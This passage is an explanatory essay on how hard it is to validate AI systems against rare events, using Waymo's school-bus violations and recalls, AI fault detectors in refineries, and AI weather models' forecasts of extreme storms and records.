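On 22 September 2025 a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street on the bus's right. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and continued along its left side. Waymo said that the bus partly blocked a driveway and that the car could not see the lights or the stop sign (Korosec, 2025, *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*).

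NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October with only this incident on file. It reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before, and it was right. The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on all its buses. On 20 November, the district's lawyers told Waymo in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025) that its cars had illegally passed buses 19 times since the school year began, an average of 1.5 times a week. One car had driven past moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

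Waymo gave its diagnosis in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to notify the regulator of a recall. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from delaying priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

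The fault therefore came from two features that each had a sensible purpose. A test that checked only whether the car detected the bus and slowed down could have missed the fault, because the car could do both and then set off too early.

Waymo decided on 30 October to install a fix outside its normal release schedule, and did so between 5 and 17 November. When it filed the recall on 10 December, all 3,067 affected vehicles already had the new software. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault. It also said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

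The August release may not explain every violation. Education Week (2026) reported nine in Atlanta since May 2025, about three months before that release.

The district and the company also disagreed about whether the fix was working. Five of Austin's 19 violations came after a 5 November letter in which, the district said, Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. The installation took until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have been running the old software. But Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025) counted at least three incidents in Austin after the update, which the old software doesn't explain.

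### More violations, and a federal query

In early December, the Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session, to which Waymo brought two cars. The district's transport director described the session as a test of the software and told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Waymo called it a "collaborative data collection" on light patterns and conditions, and said that its performance had improved materially since the update (Fox 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

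An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause from the one in the recall report. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the stop.

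The NTSB later added an incident of 25 March to its investigation, according to the Austin radio station Talk1370. An assistant chief of the school district's police told the Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "The Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, which did change its software, but the cases do differ, because a ticket may correct one person's driving while a software fault is present in every car that runs the software.

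On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, says that most of the reported incidents occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents. It has not yet concluded that the fix failed.

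Waymo responded that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes that statement and notes that the total number of incidents is confidential in NHTSA's filing. Waymo's and NHTSA's accounts can both be true if most of the later violations happened between November and March. However, a citation requires a camera or a police officer, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence of improvement than a lack of violations.

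### How a familiar scenario stays thinly sampled

Much of Waymo's driving takes place when no school buses are running. The Austin school district asked the company to stay off the roads during school-run times, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. Over a typical school year of 180 days, those periods add up to about a sixth of all the hours in a calendar year. Waymo's cars reached 100 million miles in July, when most American schools are closed.

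Even in term time, encounters with stopped school buses are brief and make up little of the driving. Waymo told Education Week that its cars have thousands of them each week. If there are 3,000 a week and each lasts 30 seconds, they take up 25 hours. At an average of 20 mph, two million miles take 100,000 hours, so the encounters would account for 0.025% of driving time.

The fault occurred only if the car met a stopped bus and the software also calculated that the car was obstructing something. If this happened in one of every 1,000 encounters with a stopped bus, the whole fleet would produce about three failures a week, enough for a school district with cameras to notice. But a trial of 100,000 miles before release would include only about 150 encounters, with about an 86% chance of no failures. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, soon after most of the fleet had received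 the release, which fits this pattern.

A catalogue of scenarios might not have helped. Any competent tester in the United States would include a stopped school bus and could truthfully record that the system had passed. But encounters with a stopped bus differ in the direction of approach, the bus's lights, what blocks the view and who is waiting behind. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of encounters, and the combination that mattered here involved a prediction inside the software, which nobody could see from the street.

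### Why the fix is hard to verify

Before the fix, Austin's cameras were recording 1.5 violations a week. If violations occur independently at a steady rate, two school weeks without one would show, at 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen below its old level. Showing a tenfold reduction would take 20 such weeks, or more than half a school year. Showing a hundredfold reduction would take 200, or over five school years, and Waymo would have changed the software many times by then.

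After the fix, the district's count of violations rose from 19 on 20 November to 24 in mid-January, a period with about five weeks of school, excluding holidays. At the old rate, the expected number would have been seven or eight, with about a 24% chance of five or fewer. Five violations in five weeks is consistent with a true rate of 0.3 to 2.3 a week. On these numbers alone, the fix might have prevented most violations or none.

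The session in the parking lot could not have settled the question either. Suppose each car met a bus every two minutes for four hours, giving 240 encounters in total. A perfect result would put the failure rate below about 1.2%. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the cars would have a 79% chance of completing the session without a failure. A parking lot also lacks the queue of traffic that might lead the software to calculate that the car is in the way.

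A violation count means little without the number of encounters. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. That number is also needed to check the claim that the cars do better than people. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's 24 are about 0.7% of the half-year figure, so its cars did better than the average Austin driver only if they made up more than about 0.7% of the vehicles that encountered a stopped bus.

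Finally, different causes can produce the same violation. The software change described in the recall report keeps the car from prioritizing traffic flow over waiting for the bus, but it would not stop a remote assistant from misreading an image. If NHTSA finds that most of the later incidents involved remote assistants, the change may have worked as intended even though Waymo's cars still passed stopped school buses. The answer may take a while, since Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

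### When many cars meet the same problem

Waymo has had similar trouble with other hazards. In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads (NHTSA, 2026). In June it recalled 3,871 because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

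The construction-zone problem then came back. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said none of these incidents had caused a collision or injury. It withdrew from freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles.

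The three incidents on 9 November should not count as three independent pieces of evidence, because cars that share their software, and perhaps a map and a stretch of road, are likely to make the same mistake.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 broke the zero-failure bound's assumption of independence on a much larger scale. Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the road, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service. California's Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services, said it was looking into the incident.

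Waymo said its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation, and the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this weakness in the shared queue, because the assistant would have answered promptly.

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much information is lost when outcomes go together. If *n* outcomes all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, they are worth about

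*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent outcomes for estimating a failure rate. With 7,000 crossings and a correlation of only 0.01, the result is about 99. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are good evidence that its cars can handle a dark junction. They are much weaker evidence about the next power cut, because they all come from the same one.

Rare conditions are especially prone to this because floods, blackouts and snowstorms affect many cars at the same time, whereas ordinary trips are spread over many days and places. A fleet may drive for years and go through only two or three blackouts.

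### Ways to shorten road validation

Researchers can get more information from each mile by picking out the unusual parts. Waymo's researchers did this for *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public dataset of 4,021 driving clips of situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving, such as unusual road works and debris. On the assumptions above, a stopped school bus would fall just under that threshold. There is often more than one reasonable way to respond, so human raters scored several possible paths for the car, and researchers can compare their own system's choice with those.

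A developer can use the dataset to find weaknesses that would take a very long time to appear in a random sample. But because Waymo chose the clips for their rarity, a system's score on them does not estimate its reliability in service. Recorded traffic also cannot react to what the system does, whereas simulators can generate other road users' responses.

Another proposal is to combine mileage with what the assessor already knows. Strigini and others have developed a cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a limited prior belief and then assumes the worst about everything else. For example, suppose that design reviews and other tests make an assessor 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate *r*. The worst case consistent with that belief is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly *r*/10 and a 10% chance that it is just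 above *r*. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as people are

9*e*^(0.9*rn*) to 1

For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1, which takes about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts out only 50% confident needs about 300 million miles, more than the 275 million required without a prior belief. The reduction in miles therefore comes entirely from the earlier evidence. An assessor impressed by Waymo's testing before September 2025 would have had good reason to lower that 90% starting confidence afterwards.

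Counting encounters instead of miles is probably the best option for a known hazard such as the school bus. If Waymo's cars meet about 3,000 stopped buses a week, one week without a violation would support a failure rate below one in 1,000, but supporting a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 100 school weeks. Waymo is in a much better position to do this than a school district with cameras on its own buses. But the cars' logs would have to include the buses that the software failed to recognise, so Waymo would need to check the logs against an independent record, such as footage from the cameras on the buses.

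## Refineries and chemical plants, where faults are stopped before they are recorded

A refinery may run for years without the fault that its monitoring software is meant to detect. Sensors record temperatures, pressures and flows around the clock, but nearly all of the data come from normal operation, because staff and safety equipment stop most faults early.

### How prevention removes the data

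Suppose a cooling pump starts to fail and the temperature in a reactor rises. An operator notices within ten minutes and switches to the spare pump. The record shows a small bump in temperature, which people might not label as a fault, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the switch. If the operator misses the rise, an interlock (a device that shuts equipment down when a reading crosses a limit) stops the reactor, and the record of the fault ends there.

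Maintenance staff then replace the pump, perhaps with a different model, so the next failure will probably look different. Records from other sites are of limited help because their equipment, raw materials and sensors differ. Even a single plant changes over time. *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, tells developers to recheck and retune a fault detector after every major repair, and to watch for changes to neighbouring equipment, which can alter the sun and wind reaching the monitored equipment.

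Plants present two of the same obstacles as road testing. Companies can seldom stage dangerous faults (Werner, Arweiler and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset*), and they usually keep their data private (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025, *NoBOOM*).

### Separate requirements for missed faults and false alarms

Japan's industry and labour ministries and its fire agency wrote the guideline because plant owners had no agreed way to judge whether AI was reliable enough to use. One owner told them that the company would therefore leave only unimportant equipment to AI, and that such equipment might not need maintenance anyway.

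Under the guideline, a plant owner derives the requirements for the machine-learning component from what the whole system must achieve. Requirements that prevent injury or damage come under "risk avoidance", and those that make the plant more efficient come under "performance". The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) applies this method to seven systems. In one of them, the engineering company Chiyoda and the refiner Seibu Oil built a detector that predicts what a sensor should read from the rest of the plant's data. A large gap between the predicted and actual readings can indicate a fault.

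The first two columns of the table summarise the requirements for this detector. The third gives the data a tester would need to check each requirement.

| The plant's need | Requirement for the detector | Data needed for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Catch faults early and correctly | Miss as few faults as possible | Recorded faults |
| Avoid wasting operators' time | Keep false alarms below a threshold | Normal operation |
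| Leave time to respond | Give the result before a set deadline | Faults with a known starting time |
| Narrow down the cause | Name the right cause at or above a set rate | Faults with a known cause |

Missed faults and false alarms need separate requirements because a developer can reduce either by allowing more of the other. A more sensitive detector catches more faults but also reacts to more harmless fluctuations. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, similarly distinguished two kinds of error in software that estimates pipe-wall thickness. Overestimating the thickness is a safety error, while underestimating it leads to unnecessary maintenance.

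The requirement on false alarms has a threshold, while missed faults need only be "as few as possible". The Liaison Council explains that plants have too few past faults, of too few kinds, to support a threshold for missed faults. It expects a detector at least to recognise the recorded faults and simulated situations that are clearly abnormal. This is reasonable given the data. If a detector catches all of 20 recorded faults, the zero-failure bound shows only that it misses fewer than about 14% of faults. To support a rate below 1%, it would have to catch 299 faults in a row, which would take 150 years at a plant that records two a year. But without a threshold, a detector can hardly fail the requirement unless it misses a fault already on record.

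The guideline can be lenient because the ministries assume that other protection is in place. In its example of a fault detector, an operator reviews each alarm and independent interlocks can still stop the plant. The ministries tentatively give the detector a safety level of 0.1, where the possible levels are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. At that level, developers must sample normal operation exhaustively but do not have to cover every kind of abnormality in the training data.

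### Training on normal data only

The usual workaround for the shortage of faults is to train a detector on normal data alone. The model learns which combinations of readings are typical and raises an alarm when new readings are too far from them. Testers can then keep every recorded fault for the test. If they used half of 20 faults for training, detecting all ten of the rest would show only that the miss rate is below 26%.

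*A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues, 2022) recommends a protocol of this kind, in which testers train on half of the normal data and test on the other half together with all the anomalies. Other researchers split the whole dataset in two and discard the anomalies from the training half, which leaves fewer anomalies for testing.

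Such a test gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate if the normal data cover the seasons, raw materials and production rates the plant will encounter. It also shows whether the detector would have caught the faults already on file. It is a much weaker guide to whether the detector will catch the next fault, which may be of a different kind.

A detector trained this way recognises what is unusual, which may not be what is dangerous. Switching a refinery to a new crude oil could set off alarms for days without any fault, while a sensor stuck at a plausible value might cause no alarm. Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a cooling pipe slowly clogs, the controller opens a valve wider and the temperature stays normal, so the valve's position may be the only early sign. The training data can contain unnoticed faults like this, which the model would learn as normal. The ministries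 therefore ask for an expert to confirm that "normal" data really are normal.

Alvarez and colleagues recommend comparing methods by setting each one's alarm threshold to whatever gives its best score on the test data. This is fair for comparing methods, but it exaggerates how well any of them would do in a plant, where nobody can tune the threshold to faults that have not happened yet.

### A controller tested on one year of records

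Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from the results, to build a system that recommends settings for a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Untrained software could not be allowed to experiment on a working plant, so the developers trained it on a simulator. They then tested it on the past year's data from the real equipment.

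If the plant operates abnormally for one hour in 10,000, a test year of 8,760 hours contains about 53 minutes of abnormal operation on average. Abnormal hours tend to come together. If each episode lasts four hours, the plant has one about every four and a half years, and four years in five contain none. A particular kind of fault that occurs once in ten years has a 90% chance of being absent from the test year.

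A year of data is much better evidence about routine changes. The ministries distinguish steady operation from unsteady operation, such as start-ups, shutdowns and changes of product. In a refinery that Chiyoda describes, operators switch to a new type of crude oil about every three days, or about 120 times a year, and each switch takes half a day of difficult manual adjustment. Unsteady operation can therefore be both normal and well recorded, although a year of data from a plant that shuts down annually would include only one restart.

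The real data also help check the simulator. If the simulator misrepresents how the column behaves on a cold day, the controller may perform badly on the winter records. But the Liaison Council recommends simulators because real measurements rarely cover conditions such as operation near the equipment's upper limits, so a year of real measurements is unlikely to reveal whether the simulator is accurate there. The data also cannot show directly how the column would have responded to settings other than those the operators chose.

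Yokogawa and JSR reduce the risk by limiting the controller's output to a range that is safe for the equipment and by having an operator decide whether to use each recommendation.

### A model that must report unfamiliar conditions

The oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks designed a system that sends its settings straight to the plant, with interlocks and safety valves as a backstop. Because no operator approves each setting, the Liaison Council's summary includes a requirement that the system output "this is an unknown field" when the plant is outside the range of the training data. The developers have to keep the rate at which the system mistakes unfamiliar conditions for familiar ones below a certain level.

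A driverless vehicle must similarly recognise the edge of its operational design domain, but its manufacturer declares that domain in words, whereas here the training data determine the boundary. Checking that each reading lies between its past minimum and maximum isn't enough, because a plant may have run at high pressure on some days and at low flow on others, but never both at once.

The requirement is also hard to test, since a plant has no records of conditions it has never been in. Developers could leave the hottest weeks of the year out of the training data and see whether the model flags them as unfamiliar. That would test its response to unusual weather, but a ruptured pipe might produce very different readings. A familiar condition may also be unsafe, if the plant has always operated close to its limits.

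Once the system reports an unknown condition, a person has to take over. One purpose of the project is to run the plant with fewer people as experienced operators become scarce. The smaller crew would have less practice at running the plant by hand, and would have to take control in the conditions the system had not learned to manage.

### A benchmark with simulated faults

Researchers who lack records of real faults usually turn to the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a chemical plant published in 1993. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare five detectors. The simulated plant has five main units, including a reactor and a condenser. The dataset tracks 53 variables every three minutes and covers normal operation and 20 faults.

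The researchers trained every detector only on fault-free data. For the methods that predict or reconstruct the readings, they set the alarm threshold at three standard deviations above the average error on normal data. The best method overall was an ensemble of simple linear models, each predicting one variable from all the others. The table compares it with an LSTM, a neural network that models patterns over time. The fault types come from *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026).

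| How the simulator produces the fault | Faults reported | Accuracy of linear ensemble | Accuracy of LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden step in a variable | 6 | 98.5–99.7% | 28.6–99.3% |
| Random variation in a variable | 4 | 66.1–98.1% | 20.7–98.1% |
| Slow drift in the chemical reaction | 1 | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Sticking valve | 1 | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Unidentified | 5 | 65.4–93.2% | 19.7–94.4% |

The detectors differed most on a step change in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water. The ensemble scored 99.7% and the LSTM 28.6%. The simulated plant's controllers largely compensate for this fault, so most readings soon return to normal.

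The results cover 17 of the dataset's 20 faults. They omit faults 3, 9 and 15, which researchers widely regard as undetectable and routinely leave out, according to *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026). That paper includes all 20 faults and reports an average score of 0.77, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means perfect separation of faulty from normal data. Omitting the hardest faults makes a detector look better than it would be in a real plant, where those faults can still occur.

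Accuracy is also a misleading measure here. In the usual version of the test data, each 48-hour run has eight normal hours followed by 40 hours with a fault, so an alarm that never switched off would be right 83% of the time. If Ammar Khodja and colleagues used that version, their best detector did worse than such an alarm on five of the 17 faults, with accuracy between 65% and 70%.

### From the simulator to real equipment

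Good results on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant have not carried over well to real plants. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues, 2025) reports 119 experiments on a small glass distillation plant with a two-litre boiler, built so that faults could be caused safely. Most of the faulty runs have a fault-free counterpart. Methods that had done excellently on the simulation gave "only very poor results" in preliminary tests on the glass plant.

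*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop for 30 methods tested on data from two distillation processes in a pilot plant. Average scores were far lower than researchers commonly report for the simulated plant, and no method was consistently the best. A developer therefore cannot assume that the method that scores best on a simulated benchmark will also be the best in a refinery.

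Better simulators would help, but some faults are hard to simulate. Werner and colleagues modelled the glass plant and reproduced 36 of its 71 confirmed anomalies. Their model could reproduce faults that amount to a changed control setting, such as the wrong heating power, but not foaming or corrupted sensor data, which it does not include. Testing a detector only on the simulated anomalies would therefore not show whether it can detect foaming.

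Small plants are probably the best available source of faults with known causes and starting times. But they cannot show how often each fault occurs in a refinery, because researchers decide how often to stage each one.

### One faulty hour in 10,000

How often faults occur has a large effect on how useful an alarm is. If a detector catches 99% of faulty hours and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours, its precision (the share of alarms that are real) still depends on the fraction of hours that are faulty.

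| | Balanced test set | Plant with one faulty hour in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty hours | 10,000 | 100 |
| Normal hours | 10,000 | 999,900 |
| Real alarms | 9,900 | 99 |
| False alarms | 100 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 99% | 1% |

If *p* is the share of hours that are faulty, *d* the share of faulty hours that the detector catches and *f* the share of normal hours with a false alarm, then

precision = *pd*/(*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

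The detector is equally good in both columns. Only *p* has changed, from one in two to one in 10,000.

Balanced test sets are common enough for this to matter. Alvarez and colleagues found that some researchers fix the share of anomalies at half. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated dataset on spacecraft hinges in which normal operation is one of eight equally common classes, so seven-eighths of the records contain a fault. Balancing is a sensible way to get enough faults to measure *d*, and the same test can measure *f*. A tester can then put both rates into the formula with the plant's own value of *p*. It is a mistake to quote the precision from the test set as if it applied to the plant.

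Low precision may be tolerable if alarms are quick to check. A 1% false-alarm rate means about 88 false alarms a year, or one every four days. But a plant with 100 such detectors, each on different equipment, would have 24 a day. The guideline's low safety level assumes that an operator checks each alarm, and an operator who sees about 100 false alarms for every real one may stop checking carefully.

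One remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row. If false alarms in successive hours were independent, this would cut their rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000. In practice a drifting sensor or a new raw material can cause false alarms for hours, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting also delays the warning by an hour. The ministries want detectors to find signs of trouble from 20 or 30 minutes to a few days ahead, and an hour's delay would be too long for the fastest faults.

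For half of its alarms to be real, the detector could raise only about one false alarm in 10,100 normal hours, or one every 14 months. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 30,300 normal hours without a false alarm, or three and a half years of uninterrupted operation. Plants have plenty of normal data, but in that time the staff would probably repair or replace some equipment, and the guideline calls for the detector to be checked and tuned again after a major repair.

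## AI weather models trained without the strongest hurricanes

Weather archives contain some rare extremes, so researchers can measure the effect of missing data by deleting them. A plant owner with 20 recorded faults has no such way to tell how much better a detector would be with 200. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest tropical cyclones from an AI model's training data and then tested it on Category 5 storms, the most severe kind. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but missing from the record.

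### How a model learns from past weather

Conventional forecasting programs, known as numerical models, use the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while AI weather models learn from examples. Most AI models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a numerical model.

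Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, an early AI model that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead:

*x*(*t* + 6 hours) = *M*(*x*(*t*), *θ*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the state of the atmosphere at time *t*, described by 20 variables on a global grid, *M* is a neural network and *θ* stands for its adjustable parameters. Training adjusts *θ* to reduce the average error between the network's predictions and the archive. To forecast five days ahead, the program runs the network 20 times, using each prediction as the next starting point. This is at least 10,000 times faster than running a leading numerical model. But the network contains no equations for how a hurricane works, so it can learn about hurricanes only from the examples in the archive.

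### Deleting the strong storms

The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues deleted every snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). They also deleted the two snapshots before each of these, because the model is partly trained to predict two steps ahead. This removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the training data.

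A model might do worse simply because it had less data, so the researchers made a control set by deleting a quarter of the snapshots at random while keeping all the strong storms. For each of two more sets, they deleted strong storms from only one ocean basin.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter deleted, strong storms kept | About as good as with complete data |
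| Strong storms deleted everywhere | Far too weak |
| Strong storms deleted in the western Pacific | In that basin, much better than with strong storms deleted everywhere |
| Strong storms deleted in the North Atlantic | In that basin, much better than with strong storms deleted everywhere |

They trained five models on each set, from different random starting points, and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. With 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm, this gave 5,100 forecasts for each of the first three training sets.

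Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 mph in 24 hours in 2023, shows the difference. Nearly all the forecasts from models trained on complete data had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, although about a day late. Every forecast from models trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for the full five days. Anyone relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm. The output included no warning that the model was outside its training data, which ENEOS's refinery controller is supposed to provide.

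The results for all 20 storms were similar. When a forecast began the day before a storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the model trained without strong storms predicted some strengthening and then almost none. When the forecast began a day after that point, the model predicted that the storm would weaken towards the pressures in its training data.

The usual scores would not have shown this. The models trained with and without strong storms were about equally good at forecasting global weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and even the paths of the Category 5 storms.

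Sun and colleagues also checked whether poor physics could explain the failure. In a real cyclone, wind and pressure balance each other in a known way. The forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre whether or not the training data included strong storms, so the missing examples are a more likely cause.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of weather. The researchers expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in much the same way, but testing this would mean training each one from scratch several times. FourCastNet needs relatively little computing power to train, yet each of its 25 versions took about a week on four graphics processors.

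### Borrowing from another ocean

Training on strong storms in one ocean helped the model forecast them in another. When the researchers removed strong storms from the training data for only one basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, the model forecast strengthening for every test storm in that basin, and for many it predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. These forecasts were still generally worse than those made with complete data. In the western Pacific, which accounted for about half of the deleted data, they were comparable for only three of 13 storms.

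Storms outside the tropics did not help, even though many of those left in the training data had central pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. The winds around the two kinds of storm behaved differently even when their central pressures were similar.

This suggests that borrowing rare cases works when the same mechanism produces them. By the same reasoning, a refinery could probably learn more from a pump of the same design that failed at another site than from an equally large temperature rise with a different cause.

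An event that is unprecedented in one region may have precedents elsewhere in a model's training data. In 2024, two AI models forecast heavy rain over Dubai up to eight days ahead, although the total was about twice the highest in the region's training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) notes that other researchers attribute this success to similar events elsewhere in the world. Smart Cities Dive (2026) quotes Hassanzadeh as saying that the models can forecast an event with no precedent in one region if it "occurred once in a while in another region". A tester checking whether a scenario is new to a model therefore has to search all of its training data, including data from other regions.

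### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in real forecasts rather than in an experiment with deleted data. It defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 for that grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, land areas outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

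Over all weather in 2020, three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) mostly had smaller errors than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution numerical model. For record-breaking weather, HRES did better at almost every forecast length, and its advantage was largest in forecasts only a few days ahead. The results for 2018 were similar.

The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. A cap on the forecasts would produce this pattern. If the old record is *r* and the new temperature is *r* + *m*, a model that never forecasts more than *r* is wrong by at least

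(*r* + *m*) − *r* = *m*

If the old record were 40°C, a model that could not forecast above it would be at least 1°C too low on a day that reached 41°C and at least 5°C too low at 45°C. Zhang and colleagues describe the actual cap as soft, because the models can exceed old records but tend not to go far enough. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by much less, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin by which the record was broken.

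These were local records, and many of the temperatures must have been ordinary elsewhere, just as a record for Siberia may be mild for the Sahara. The AI models still underestimated these records, so examples from other regions do not always help as much as they seem to have in Dubai.

Testing only on cases where an extreme occurred can favour a model that forecasts extremes too often. A model that predicted record heat every day would look excellent on record-breaking days. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by also counting false alarms and by running a separate comparison on cases where the forecasts exceeded the record. HRES performed better in both checks.

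The 162,751 records provide less evidence than the same number of independent records would, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells. If the correlation between them were only 0.01, they would be worth about 100 independent records, by the formula for correlated outcomes used for Waymo's dark traffic lights. The consistency of the results across two years, several climate zones and three kinds of record is more persuasive than the number of records. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

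### A reply from newer models

All the AI models in that comparison were deterministic, meaning they give a single forecast. Developers often train such models to minimise squared error, which pushes the forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to have winds of 100 or 160 km/h, the best forecast by this measure is 130 km/h, which doesn't show that winds could reach 160 km/h. Probabilistic models produce many forecasts, called an ensemble, and can show both outcomes.

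In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three probabilistic AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength. They measured how much probability each system assigned to the storm's actual position.

| Season | Storms scored for position | AI model | Storms on which it beat the physics-based ensemble |
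|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | 106 | GenCast | 68% |
| 2021–2023 | 106 | FourCastNet 3 | 58% |
| 2025 | 41 | GenCast, operational version | 78% |
| 2025 | 41 | FGN | About 90% |

In 2025, FGN and GenCast also outperformed the physics-based ensemble by a wider margin around cyclones than over the globe as a whole. The storms they predicted had a realistic relationship between wind and pressure. But both models underestimated peak winds in short- and medium-range forecasts, and the spread of their ensembles did not accurately reflect the uncertainty.

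The test included only storms known to have become hurricanes, so it could not measure how often the models predict hurricanes that never form. The position scores leave out 31 of the 178 storms because too few forecasts from at least one model contained a matching storm, and these storms may have been the hardest to predict. Chalumeau and colleagues note that in another benchmark, TCBench, an American physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the AI ensembles.

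Most importantly, these models' training data still included strong cyclones. The evaluation is good evidence that AI models can forecast hurricanes of a familiar strength, and so do not fail on all extremes. It does not test whether they can forecast a storm stronger than any in their training data. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now repeating its comparison on probabilistic models, which should help to settle the question.

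### The 2026 hurricane season

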